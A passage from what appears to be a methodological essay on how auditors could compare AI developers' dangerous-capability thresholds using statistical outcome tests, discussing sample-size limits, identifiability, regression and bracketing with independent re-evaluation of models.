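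### Which methods a few dozen determinations can support

Auditors have too little data to use the threshold test. The North Carolina data contain more than 180,000 searches, about 29% of them successful, while the comparison of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's cyber decisions had six determinations and three flags. The Bayesian model would still produce thresholds and intervals from so few decisions, but they would mostly reflect the auditor's assumptions.

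The structure of the data is also a problem. If developers take the place of racial groups and risk domains take the place of departments, then $R$ developers and $D$ domains give fewer unknowns than observations only when

$$(R-2)(D-2) > 2 .$$

A comparison of two developers cannot meet this condition. Meeting it requires at least five developers that each have thresholds for biology, cyberattacks and AI R&D. Anthropic does not qualify because it had no cyber threshold.

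Gaebler and Goel's test needs only two rates from each developer, but they must be accurate. With about a dozen models per developer, the two comparisons would agree by chance up to half the time even if the developers were identical, and the auditor would then report a difference that doesn't exist.

A regression with one shared $b$ is feasible with a few dozen determinations if they include flagged and unflagged models from each developer at similar levels of capability. The auditor should use a method that works even when the predictors perfectly separate flagged from unflagged models, and should report an interval for each threshold. The interval will often be several index points wide, and adding determinations about models far from the threshold hardly narrows it.

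Bracketing works with as few as two models from each developer, and an independent evaluator could make it much more reliable by retesting just those models. For biology, the evaluator would run the same tests on o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with the same tools and without safeguards. If Gemini 3 Pro clearly outperformed GPT-5, the evidence that Google DeepMind applied a higher threshold than OpenAI would no longer depend on a general index. The evaluator would need both companies to provide versions without safeguards, including versions of models they have since replaced.
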